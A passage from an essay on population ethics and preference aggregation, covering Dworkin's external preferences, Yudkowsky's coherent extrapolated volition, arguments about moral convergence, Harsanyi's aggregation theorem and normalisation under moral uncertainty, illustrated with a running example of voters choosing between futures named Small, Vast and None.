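Dworkin would also exclude preferences about one's own life if they depend on moral views about what others should have. Chang thinks this goes too far. If people recycle out of concern for others, a planner who ignored that motive would see their effort as a waste and try to stop them. Chang would count moral beliefs when they shape a person's own life, but not when that person wants to impose them on others. So Ann's refusal to upload would count even if her reasons were moral, but her wish to stop Ben would not.

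The exclusion works much less well for questions about population. People already alive do equally well in Small, Vast and None, so their personal preferences don't favour any of the three. All the votes in the running example are external, and excluding them leaves a three-way tie. In the dispute over wild nature, the only human preferences left would be those of people who use wild places, such as hikers and hunters. The choice between leaving a river alone and managing it to reduce suffering would then depend on which option better suited the people who use it, for example for fishing.

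Counting the personal preferences of future people would break the tie between the futures, but only by letting each future supply its own supporters.

Dworkin answered this later in 1976, in a reply to readers' letters in The New York Review of Books. He explained that external preferences are not bad in themselves, and that nobody could be a liberal without having some. He objects to treating their popularity as a reason for a policy. Officials may still support a policy with what he calls an ideal argument, which appeals directly to a moral principle. If equality is good, they can promote it even if most people dislike it.

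On this view, officials in the running example could choose Vast because more welfare is better, but not because 40 per cent of voters think so. The position is consistent, but it requires officials to know which axiology is right. In the law school cases, Dworkin could appeal to the principle that everyone deserves equal concern. That principle doesn't help officials choose between these futures, because it doesn't determine how many people there should be.

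Harsanyi's original test is a narrower filter that removes only ill will. It would keep the votes of all three groups, since none of them is malicious. But it wouldn't protect people from those who mean well, because it would also keep the votes of a missionary who, out of love for people's souls, wants to force them to convert, and of Ann, who may want to save Ben's life.

A compromise would be to ignore a preference about how other people live only when it conflicts with what those people want for themselves. This would rule out forced conversion and exclude Ann's and Ben's preferences about each other. It would still count the votes on Small, Vast and None, because choosing among them does not override what anyone alive wants for their own life.

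This compromise is hardest to apply when people want their descendants to stay human or keep their religion. Those descendants have no preferences yet, and their upbringing will partly shape what they come to want. A rule that protects a living person's wish to leave a religion does not cover raising that person's grandchildren so that they never think of leaving.

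## Acting only on what people would agree on after reflection

Harsanyi wanted society to count people's extrapolated preferences, but those preferences may still conflict. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) adds a rule for that case, which is to act only where they agree. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed CEV in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the first goal for an AI powerful enough to determine humanity's future. He thought programmers had no right to decide that future for everyone else and would probably decide badly. He wrote that if he tried to list ten inalienable rights for the AI to protect, he would get at least three wrong.

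### What the AI would extrapolate

Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV applies the same idea to harder questions. It asks what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. Growing up together means that the AI should predict how people would influence one another, rather than what each would conclude alone. In another example, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. He says Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so his extrapolated volition doesn't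 include killing Steve.

Yudkowsky used three terms for what can make an extrapolated wish a poor guide, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them.

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the wish is | You have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | You would not want a banana if you got one, and would complain if you didn't |
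| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now | At a short distance you would readily agree, and at a long distance you would be baffled |

Spread, muddle and distance all occur in population ethics. If a person's ranking of futures depends on which example they thought about last, it has a lot of spread. A person who accepts all five of Arrhenius's conditions is muddled, since the conditions contradict each other. If someone who now finds the Repugnant Conclusion absurd would accept it after years of argument, their later judgement is at a medium distance from their current one.

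### How much agreement it takes

CEV gives a wish more weight when more people share it, but also when they feel it more strongly or have a more settled philosophy behind it. The wish gets less weight when others disagree, unless their opposition is muddled. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky gives no formula, so it's unclear whether a quarter of humanity with firm convictions could outweigh the rest.

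Bringing about a particular future also requires more agreement than preventing one. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

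Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules before he finished the essay. If the AI always had to strike a compromise, people could hardly ever replace the programmers' first attempt with something better, because any change to that requirement would itself have to be a compromise. So he reclassified the rules as guesses about what a pleasant world might need, and allowed them into the starting procedure only if they didn't get in the way of improving it. That procedure is meant to find out what system people would want, and a strong enough agreement might rewrite the procedure entirely, so the original proposal leans towards caution but doesn't guarantee it. Yudkowsky left both versions in the text and warned that he might abandon CEV altogether in 2005.

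This approach also doesn't guarantee anyone's rights. Yudkowsky called it a real possibility that a united 80 per cent of humanity would disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He considered giving each person their own wish instead, but rejected this as a starting point because a collective procedure can later hand decisions over to individuals, whereas separate wishes provide no way to change the rules for everybody. His main safeguard was a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the AI, but could not alter the outcome.

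### Where people do not agree

Yudkowsky's later restatement on Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, is more definite about what the AI should do when people disagree. The AI would do what most existing people would want if they knew everything it knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would not intervene where their wishes still differed. If people agree that they don't want a machine to turn them into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should stop the machine and leave the toppings alone.

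In 2004 Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not want anything coherent. The later text treats that result as a sign that somebody has defined extrapolation badly, since people surely agree on something. It allows the programmers to try another definition, but not a dozen, because the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

Some disagreements have to be settled. If two people want juice and you can fetch only one kind, Arbital recommends a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you might toss a coin to decide whose preference to follow. The size of humanity's population is a similar case, because people can't each have a different total population the way they can each choose their own pizza toppings.

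In the restatement, a minority with strong preferences can still affect the outcome. Few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligent AI, so a small group that cared intensely about animals could be enough to protect them. Yudkowsky compares this to a parliament whose members each have limited influence and use it on the issues that matter most to them. In 2023 he added a warning from Thomas Cederborg about letting a randomly chosen member become dictator if the parliament fails to agree. Suppose 1 per cent of members want to create a hell for everybody else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Without an agreement, the others face a 99 per cent chance of heaven (+1) and a 1 per cent chance of hell (-100), an average of -0.01. They would do better to accept a future worth 0 to them, so the 1 per cent could demand everything. Yudkowsky agreed that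 this rules out a random dictator as the fallback.

He also proposed a check in case most of humanity turned out to be selfish, for instance by accepting a world in which they could own and hurt artificial people. The AI would check the result against the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors. If they would reject it, the AI would repeat the extrapolation, leaving out the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. If the contributors would reject the new result too, the AI would shut down. This might prevent a disaster, but it gives a small group a veto over what everyone else agrees on.

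Future people, animals and the dead have no vote, so their interests count only if living people would care about them after reflection. A commenter on the page doubts that everyone would accept this as the obvious boundary, and imagines a woman with many children who wants future generations to count too. The commenter also points out that external preferences are almost certain to conflict, because satisfying any of them uses up resources.

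### Why people might agree

Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to remove several sources of disagreement, such as factual mistakes, poor reasoning and impulses people would rather not have. He also thinks the wishes of groups that hate each other cancel out, because they want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, reinforce each other. This may be a reason to expect less cruelty after reflection. It has less bearing on Small and Vast, because goodwill towards everyone doesn't determine how many people there should be.

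Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, sets out further reasons for optimism before arguing against them. One is that people with very different outlooks already value health, wealth and autonomy. Another is that many apparent moral disputes are partly factual. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and advanced AI could help them find out who is right.

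Values have also converged somewhat. Over the last few centuries, attitudes to slavery, civil rights and the position of women have generally become more liberal, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. The World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, finds that as societies industrialise and then move into a knowledge economy, they shift from traditional to secular values, and from prioritising survival to prioritising self-expression.

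Some philosophers, such as Michael Smith, expect agreement because they hold that claims about what we have reason to do are claims about what we would all want if we were fully rational. If so, people who still disagree after reflection can't all be fully rational.

### Why agreement might not last

Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing about what makes life good. Forethought expects this agreement to break down as technology improves. One person may think that only pleasure matters, while another thinks that people should get what they want. Today both would cure the same diseases. If technology gave people far more control over minds, the first might aim for a state of constant bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might see little value in it.

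Some present agreement may also come from pressure to conform. In the 19th century the Mormon Church treated polygamy as a defining practice. After intense pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their agreement with other Americans is weak evidence of what either group would have concluded on its own.

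People have also done very little moral reflection so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who are still close together after ten metres because they set out from the same spot. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree will be about 17 centimetres apart at that point, but about 1.7 miles apart after a hundred miles. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers back together. Someone who thinks moral truth would do so can reject it, so it matters to the argument whether such a truth exists.

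The historical trend is also hard to interpret. It may reflect who happened to industrialise first, or which values help a modern economy grow, and neither would necessarily keep pushing values in the same direction. Countries can also move in the same direction while growing further apart. If one country moves from 40 to 45 on a scale of self-expression while another moves from 60 to 80, the gap between them grows from 20 to 35.

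A change that looks like progress on one view can be a loss on another. American fertility fell below four children per woman in the late 19th century. Forethought calculates that if it had never done so, the United States would now have more than a billion people. On the total view, the fall in family size was arguably an enormous loss, though few people would count it among the era's moral failures. Social movements are also unlikely to correct mistakes of this kind. Oppressed groups have often changed other people's views by campaigning for themselves, which people who never exist can't do.

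### With and without moral truth

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreement on the best future is unlikely whether or not there are moral facts. They count it as agreement only if most people with power both accept an accurate view of what is good and want to act on it.

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If they are right, careful thinkers are more likely to agree. But the true view could seem very strange to people today and demand things they don't want to do. On one theory, believing that something is wrong automatically gives you some motivation to avoid it, so people might choose not to learn what is wrong. Someone who avoids lectures about giving to charity may already be doing this. On the rival theory, a person can accept a moral truth and feel no motivation to act on it, like someone who believes they ought to give more but doesn't.

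If there are no objective moral truths, the gap between morality and people's wishes is smaller, but people have less reason to agree. On the simplest version of this view, one outcome is better than another, from your standpoint, if you prefer it, and people prefer different things. On a more sophisticated version, it is better if you would prefer it after idealising your views. People's preferences would then converge if there were one correct way to idealise their views, but anyone who doubts that morality is objective has little reason to think there is one.

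Forethought calls the remaining choices free parameters, meaning that neither facts nor logic can settle them. Even two people who agree that only pleasure and pain matter may disagree about which possible experiences are best, or what sort of brain produces the most pleasure for the resources it uses. In population ethics, a critical level of 10 is no more logical than one of 12, and people could require 10 or 10,000 times as much happiness as suffering.

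To reflect, people have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions compared with a theory's simplicity, how to resolve contradictions, and how far they are willing to move from their original views. These choices could determine which of Arrhenius's five conditions they give up.

This argument weakens some uses of CEV more than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse believe that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of what is possible, so on their view even small disagreements could lose much of the possible value. They therefore put more hope in trade between groups than in agreement. Preventing a disaster that almost everyone would hate requires much less agreement. Two people with critical levels of 10 and 12 can agree that nobody should live in agony, though they may disagree about whether to create ten trillion people at +11.

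### Which idealised self to trust

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) questions whether an idealised self can have the authority these proposals give it. He is sympathetic to the view that what is valuable for you depends on what an ideal version of you would value. But people have a jumble of feelings, habits and principles, and no one part of the brain stores their real goals so that the rest could be corrected to match. Different ways of making these consistent would produce different idealised selves.

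To be fully informed, Carlsmith's ideal self might need a brain the size of a galaxy. Carlsmith imagines this being showing him its perfect world, in which patterns of light bounce around tiny machines to compute something he has no words for. As far as the being can explain, the computation isn't conscious. The alternative is a field of happy puppies. If the being says that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, it is unclear whether it has seen something precious that Carlsmith can't or has just become alien to him. He would agree with the being if he went through the same process, but brainwashing would also make him agree.

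Ordinary cases raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad logic, but altruists who read it tend to become egoists. Being fully informed seems to require reading it. Afterwards the reader will think they learned a better way to live, while an altruist who hasn't read it may think it corrupts people.

Yudkowsky saw part of this difficulty. He rejected asking what you would count as wisdom if you were wiser, because the question is circular. He would first ask what you would count as wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, then let that improved self choose the next definition, keeping track of how far the process had moved from your present self. He also thought that wishes distant enough to baffle your present self should be able to block an action more easily than start one.

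Checking the result against present opinion doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yudkowsky expects something about any good future to horrify people today, much as interracial marriage would have horrified most Americans in 1800. Horror at the result could therefore be a sign of moral progress or of a process gone wrong. Carlsmith concludes that we can't put off deciding what to value by forever trying to approximate an ideal self. People have to decide, as they are now, how far to trust such a self.

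### Whether people want to reflect

Wei Dai, who described the villain who copies himself, worries that people who write about AI and ethics tend to assume that everyone is like them, unsure about morality and keen to reason their way to better answers. He suspects that most people's morality depends more on status. They adopt the beliefs that earn respect in their group and experience those beliefs as plain facts, so they see little need to examine them.

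One reply is that status affects the values people profess more than the values they hold. If so, people's extrapolated values might be more alike than their professed ones. Wei Dai asked why anyone should believe this. It is hard to test because people who want approval have reasons to hide the difference between what they profess and what they value, even from themselves.

Forethought shares this doubt. Politicians choose advisers who already agree with them, and they ask how to achieve their aims but seldom whether those aims are wrong. People might use AI advisers in the same way, without questioning their religion or their special concern for biological humans. Even people willing to reflect might not act on their conclusions. For example, you might suspect that after years of ethical thought you would no longer put your partner's interests above a stranger's, but still buy your partner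 a birthday present today.

CEV doesn't need people to reflect, because the AI would predict what they would conclude. But Yudkowsky wants each person's wishes extrapolated as that person would want. Suppose a believer wants the AI to keep her faith fixed and improve only the rest of her reasoning. If the AI does so, she may never agree with an atheist, however much both learn. If it questions her faith anyway, she would no longer accept the extrapolation.

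### Experiments on deliberation

The studies so far suggest that a little reflection changes people's views only modestly. Asking Caviola's participants to think hard moved their average answers only slightly towards the total view, and the arguments in Coleman's studies did little to change how people ranked extinction among other problems.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, found more agreement. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and asked them how a chatbot should respond to a difficult message. Participants could choose a message from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, or one asking about the weapons used in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

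The language model GPT-4 interviewed each person about what they would pay attention to when responding, and turned the answers into a short description of a value. One value was encouraging the girl to make her own choice, and another was helping her find people with more life experience. GPT-4 then wrote stories about somebody who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second.

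The result, which Klingefjord and colleagues call a moral graph, had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle. Among participants, 89 per cent thought the position of their own value was fair, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the others. The researchers prefer the graph to an AI's private prediction of what people would want, because anyone can inspect it and trace a value back to those who expressed it.

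The study is good evidence that people with opposing politics can find common ground when they discuss what matters in a situation instead of repeating slogans. It is weaker evidence that they would come to agree on the dispute itself. Two people can agree on how to talk to a frightened girl and still disagree about whether abortion should be legal. An arrow also required only a majority, and the researchers left out the conflicts they couldn't resolve, about 4 per cent by their estimate.

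GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so some of the agreement may reflect persuasive writing, a risk the researchers acknowledge. Showing other participants the same pairs of values with the stories reversed would help measure this. The researchers also don't know how well the method would work in very different cultures, such as those of Nigeria or China. They expect some conflicts to have no solution both sides can accept, and would leave those to another method, such as voting.

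### What the voters could agree on

The voters choosing between Small, Vast and None have no factual errors to correct, so only new arguments could change their rankings. If reflection doesn't change the rankings, no future has the support of all three groups, and each future is the worst option for one of them. An AI that needed broad agreement before bringing about a future could not choose any of the three.

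Suppose instead that it takes less agreement to prevent a future, as in Yudkowsky's first version of the rules, and that a large enough group can block the future it ranks last.

| Share of voters needed to block a future | Blocked | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or less | Small, Vast, None | Nothing |
| More than 25%, up to 35% | Vast, None | Small |
| More than 35%, up to 40% | None | Small, Vast |
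| More than 40% | Nothing | Small, Vast, None |

The result depends on a threshold that the proposal doesn't specify. With a threshold of 30 per cent, Small is chosen because the group that ranks it last is the smallest. At 20 per cent, all three futures are blocked, yet humanity must still either continue or end. If the AI doesn't intervene, the outcome will depend on birth rates, accidents, or whoever first settles other planets.

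All three groups of voters do agree that Small would be better if its 100 million miserable people were at +90 like everyone else, and that Vast would be better if its 10 million miserable people were at +1. The futures would then score as follows, in billions of units.

| View | Small without misery | Vast without misery | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 900 | 10,000.01 | 0 |
| Critical-level (level 10) | 800 | -90,000.09 | 0 |
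| Strict suffering-focused | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The suffering-focused voters no longer mind which future happens, and the other two groups prefer Small to None, so nobody would object to choosing Small over None, even though no one's values have changed. The dispute between Small and Vast remains, with 40 per cent of the voters on one side and 35 per cent on the other. The agreement about None is also fragile, since a single person below zero would make the strict suffering-focused voters prefer None again.

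### The objection that too little would survive

Critics worry that a rule based on agreement would produce only what nobody opposes, such as better health, enough food and a house for everyone. It would leave out most of what people care about in the distant future, because they disagree about it.

Yudkowsky intended something close to this. He guessed that people would want CEV to provide "emergency first aid" and leave humanity to do the rest for itself. He also thought that people's extrapolated wishes were more likely to agree on a measure the more obviously necessary it was. A modest aim would also make it easier to predict what people would want. The AI wouldn't need to predict each person's decision if it could be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent would support a proposal.

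A minimal result in this sense could still be worth a great deal, because it could include ending hunger and most disease. But even the goods everyone wants can change how many people there are. If medicine let people live for 1,000 years instead of 80, for example, the population would eventually grow more than twelvefold unless births fell. The total-view voters would welcome the extra people as long as their lives were worth living, but the critical-level voters would want them only if crowding didn't push their welfare below 10.

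## Adding up preferences by strength

Blocking thresholds depend on how many people object to a future, but not on how strongly they object. Economists have long accounted for both by expressing each person's preferences as numbers and adding them up. The main argument for adding the numbers, rather than combining them in some other way, is a theorem Harsanyi published in 1955.

### Harsanyi's theorem

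The theorem relies on measuring preferences with gambles. Suppose Clara likes bananas best and coconuts least, so we score a banana at 1 and a coconut at 0. If she is indifferent between an apple for certain and a 60 per cent chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), her score for an apple is 0.6. Economists call these scores utilities.

Expected utility theory shows that such scores exist for anyone whose preferences meet four conditions. They can compare any two options, and their preferences contain no cycles. Mixing each of two options with the same chance of a third never changes which of the two they prefer. No outcome is infinitely better than another. Such people always prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is expected value measured in utilities.

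Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, started from three premises, which later writers usually state like this:

- Each individual's preferences satisfy expected utility theory.
- The preferences of society as a whole satisfy it too.
- Society respects unanimity, even about gambles. If an option is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, society prefers it.

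It follows that society's utility for any outcome x is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

Here u₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is a fixed positive weight, and so on for all n people.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Suppose David also likes bananas best and coconuts least, and his utility for a strawberry is 0.8. We want to know how good it is for society if Clara gets an apple and David gets a strawberry, on a scale where both getting bananas scores 1 and both getting coconuts scores 0.

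1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Clara an apple and David a strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Clara an apple and David a coconut, and tails gives Clara a coconut and David a strawberry. Each of them has the same chances in both tosses, so by the third premise the tosses are equally good.
2. Two coconuts score 0, so the first toss is worth half as much as the apple and strawberry together. The second is worth half the apple alone plus half the strawberry alone. The apple and strawberry together must therefore be worth the sum of the two separately.
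3. If David gets a coconut either way, only Clara's preferences matter. An apple for her alone is then worth 0.6 times whatever society assigns to a banana for her alone, which we can call w. Similarly, a strawberry for David alone is worth 0.8 times v, the value of a banana for him alone.
4. The apple and strawberry together are therefore worth 0.6w + 0.8v.

The weights w and v must add up to 1, because two bananas score 1, but the premises don't determine how to divide this total between Clara and David. The apple and strawberry score 0.7 with equal weights and 0.62 if Clara's weight is 0.9. If there is only one banana, it should go to whoever has the larger weight. The forum post *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares the result to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes count for more.

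We can get equal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, on which it makes no difference which person has which level of well-being. But this assumes that we can tell when two people are equally well off. In a second argument, Harsanyi imagined an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone and so prefers the outcome with the highest average utility. He thought that anyone who accepts his premises has to act as if they could compare people's well-being, even without the facts to do so objectively. In a forum comment, the philosopher Jacob Nebel describes John Broome's view that we can base such comparisons on the theorem's conclusion. On that view, choosing the weights is a moral judgement, so people who disagree morally may choose different ones.

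Each premise about society has critics. The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second in 1967. Suppose two people need the same kidney, and giving it to either would be equally good. The second premise implies that tossing a coin is no better than simply picking one of them, but many people think the toss is fairer.

The third premise looks doubtful when people agree for contradictory reasons. One supporter of a space programme may want a huge population and expect the colonies to grow, while another may want a small population and expect the colonies to stay tiny. Both prefer the programme, but at least one of them is mistaken about what it will do. Greaves cites an objection of this kind in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. It comes from the economists Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who think that individuals have the final say about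 their own tastes but that their beliefs about facts deserve less deference.

### Whether the sum is utilitarian

Utilitarians add up well-being, whereas Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities, which come from preferences between gambles. Sen objected that the two may differ. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that he therefore considered the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics.

Mogensen's example of Afryea and Beom-seok shows the difference. Either each has a welfare of 5, or a coin toss decides which of them gets 11 and which gets 0. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, which is one way to be cautious without violating expected utility theory. A certain 5 then has a utility of about 2.24, and an even chance of 11 or 0 has an expected utility of about 1.66, so both prefer the certain 5. Harsanyi's sum of their expected utilities is also higher without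 the toss, at 4.47 compared with 3.32. A utilitarian who adds up welfare accepts the toss, because it gives a total of 11 rather than 10.

With utilities like these, Harsanyi's sum supports prioritarianism, the view that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off a person is. To get utilitarianism, we also need to assume that equal gains in well-being add equal amounts of utility. Sen saw no obligation to use utilities derived from gambles in every discussion of welfare. Harsanyi replied that Sen would have people act as good utilitarians while carefully hiding it.

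Greaves thinks this dispute is mostly about words. She compares well-being to the size of boxes. We can tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which fits through a door, but "twice as big" is unclear, because a cube with twice the side length of another has four times the surface area and eight times the volume. She argues that "well-being" was similarly vague before the 1940s. People could say which of two lives was better, but "twice as good" had no settled meaning. Harsanyi was therefore free to measure well-being with gambles, and on that measure his sum is utilitarian. Greaves accepts the separate criticism that he established only a weighted sum.

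Health economists sometimes measure well-being in another way, by asking how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health. This assumes that the value of a life is the sum of the value of its years. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, whatever the measure, the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If it is reasonable to refuse a double-or-quits bet with your own well-being, society should also give priority to people who are worse off.

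### Populations of different sizes

Harsanyi's theorem assumes a fixed set of people. That assumption holds for the voters in the running example, who are alive whichever future they choose, but the theorem can't be applied directly to the people who would live in Small or Vast.

For a fixed population, the outcome with the highest average utility also has the highest total, but this may not be true when population sizes differ. Harsanyi's observer would then favor the average view, preferring an equal chance of being anyone in P, where everyone is at 90, to an equal chance of being anyone in R, where everyone is at 2. The observer's method can't evaluate None, because that outcome contains no one the observer could be.

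Comparing total utility across populations of different sizes requires a meaningful zero. In a fixed population, subtracting 10 from everyone's utility lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. But the same subtraction moves R from above P to below it, because R has a hundred times as many people. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson address this by positing a critical level, as the critical-level voters do.

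Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics: A Position-Based Axiomatic Approach*, derive the zero instead of positing it. They describe a population by how many people are in each position, where a position could be an income, a state of health or a whole life. A social planner ranks these populations, and the ranking must satisfy three axioms:

- *Weak order.* The planner can compare any two populations, and the ranking contains no cycles.
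- *Union.* Adding the same group of people to two populations doesn't change which is better.
- *Archimedean axiom.* If one population is better than another, enough copies of the better one, compared with equally many copies of the worse one, can make up for any other difference.

Rusonik and Gilboa prove that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when we can give each position a number and rank populations by adding up the numbers of all their members. The unit is arbitrary, but the zero is fixed because a position's number is positive if the planner thinks adding one person there makes things better and negative if it makes things worse.

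All three groups of voters satisfy the axioms, although they assign different numbers to a life at +1. So the theorem supports adding but leaves open what to add, and Rusonik and Gilboa don't present it as an argument for utilitarianism.

The average view violates Union. It ranks P above R on their own, but ranks adding R above adding P if 1,000 billion people have already lived at -90. Rusonik and Gilboa consider the Archimedean axiom the key assumption. It implies that raising enough people's income from $1,000 to $1,100 a month can make up for a death. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh torture rejects this axiom.

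### What counts as a strong preference

Each group of voters has already added up the numbers for each future to get a score, and to combine the groups we have to add their scores together. If each group prefers whichever gamble has the highest expected score, its scores are utilities in Harsanyi's sense. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much a point from one group is worth compared with a point from another.

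The simplest method is to multiply each group's raw scores by its share of the voters and add the results. Small gets 0.40 × 882 + 0.35 × 782 - 0.25 × 9, or about 624. None gets 0, and Vast gets about -27,501. Vast's total is so low because the critical-level voters alone contribute 0.35 × -90,001, or about -31,500.

Range normalisation rescales each group's scores so that its best future gets 1 and its worst gets 0.

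| View | Share of voters | Small | Vast | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 40% | 0.088 | 1 | 0 |
| Critical-level (level 10) | 35% | 1 | 0 | 0.991 |
| Strict suffering-focused | 25% | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.385 | 0.625 | 0.597 |

The scores between 0 and 1 correspond to gambles. The total-view voters are indifferent between Small for certain and a gamble with an 8.8 per cent chance of Vast and None otherwise. The critical-level voters are indifferent between None for certain and a gamble with a 99.1 per cent chance of Small and Vast otherwise. These preferences are the same as before, but Vast now ranks first and Small has dropped from first to last.

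Range normalisation preserves the relative strength of each person's own preferences, but not how strong they are compared with other people's. A voter who slightly prefers Vast to the other futures has the same influence as one who would die for it. People who think everyone should have an equal say may welcome this. But if a "strong" preference means caring more than other people do, range normalisation removes the differences it was supposed to measure.

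Variance normalisation also uses the middle options. It divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out they are. For the three futures, the standard deviation is about 4,520 for the total-view voters, 42,612 for the critical-level voters and 4 for the suffering-focused voters. If we subtract each group's average first, which doesn't affect the order, Vast gets 0.22, None 0.13 and Small -0.34. Range normalisation gives the same order here, though the two methods can disagree.

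Arrow's theorem rules out any satisfactory way of combining people's preferences using only their rankings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, explain that the theorem still holds if we also know how strong each person's preferences are on that person's own scale, as Sen proved in 1970. We can avoid this result only by comparing scales between people or giving up one of the theorem's conditions.

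Normalising violates the condition that the collective ranking of two options depends only on what people think of those two. With all three options available, Vast beat None by 0.625 to 0.597, and Small came last. Suppose Small becomes impossible. The total-view voters now give Vast 1 and None 0, and the other two groups do the reverse, so None wins by 0.6 to 0.4. The result changes because the suffering-focused voters consider Small much worse than Vast, so including Small shrinks the gap between their scores for None and Vast from 1 to 0.1.

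Greaves and Ord discuss this problem for normalisation over the options in a particular choice. Normalising over every possible option would avoid it, but it is hard to say what all those options are. Range normalisation also requires a best and a worst option, and on the total view there is neither, because a larger happy population is always better and a larger miserable one is always worse.

Raw scores don't have this problem, but using them assumes that they are already comparable. That assumption has some basis, since all three groups count raising a miserable person from -90 to -89 as a gain of one point. We could treat that point as worth the same to each group. Greaves and Ord call this a content-based comparison because it relies on content that the theories share.

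But we also have to choose which part of the scales to match. For example, a voter might think suffering matters 10,000 times as much as happiness. If we match this voter's scale to the total view on suffering, Small scores -8.91 and Vast 0.1. If we match it on happiness, Small scores -89,109 and Vast 1,000. Both versions represent the same preferences, including preferences about gambles, but the second gives the voter 10,000 times as much influence.

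### Large populations and high stakes

Greaves and Ord use the same arithmetic for one person who is unsure which axiology is right. They multiply each view's score by the person's credence in that view (how likely she thinks it is to be true) and add up the results to get what they call expected moral value. This method can favour a view that the person thinks is almost certainly false, if much more is at stake on that view than on its rivals.

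Suppose she has 99 per cent credence in the average view and 1 per cent in the total view, and someone proposes adding one person with a welfare of 10 to a population whose average is 50. On the total view, this is a gain of 10 whatever the population's size. On the average view, it is a loss of about 3.6 if there are 10 people to begin with, but only 0.04 if there are 1,000. If a point counts the same on both views, the expected moral value is negative for the population of 10 and positive for any population of about 400 or more. If each point on the average view counted a million times as much, the expected value would become positive at about 400 million people instead.

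The same happens with larger decisions. In one of Greaves and Ord's calculations, the present generation can give up 0.1 per cent of its lifetime welfare to reduce the chance of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. They assume that humanity would otherwise last a million years on average, with 7 billion new people each century. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view, so someone who thinks the person-affecting view is 50 times as likely as the total view should still make the sacrifice.

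A similar calculation for settling 100,000 planets gives a ratio of 100 million to 1. Both figures rely on content-based comparisons, in which the two views agree about the value of welfare for people who already exist. Under range or variance normalisation, the total view prevails only on some versions and in more complicated circumstances.

The total view doesn't prevail if the person also gives some credence to a critical-level view, because the critical-level view's stakes grow with the population too. Greaves and Ord show that the two views together behave like a single view whose critical level is a weighted average of theirs. In the running example, 40 per cent of voters have a level of 0 and 35 per cent have a level of 10, so together they act like 75 per cent of voters with a level of about 4.7. Nearly everyone in Vast is at +1, below that level, so Vast does very badly when we add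 the raw scores. If those 10 trillion people were at +5 instead, Vast would score about 2,499 and win easily, though the critical-level voters would still count each of those lives as a loss.

Expected moral value also leads to something close to the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of very happy people, even someone who is nearly certain that the total view is false must rank some vast population higher, although its members are barely above her averaged critical level. Greaves and Ord take this objection seriously and compare it to the case of a mugger who promises any reward you like in exchange for your wallet. If you think there is the slightest chance that he is telling the truth, a large enough promise seems to justify handing over the wallet.

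Greaves and Ord don't think this discredits the method in more ordinary cases. People sensibly insure their homes although the chance of a claim is below 1 per cent, and they think an honest enquirer should have at least that much credence in the total or critical-level views. But they consider it reasonable to reject the method because of its results.

### From one uncertain person to many who disagree

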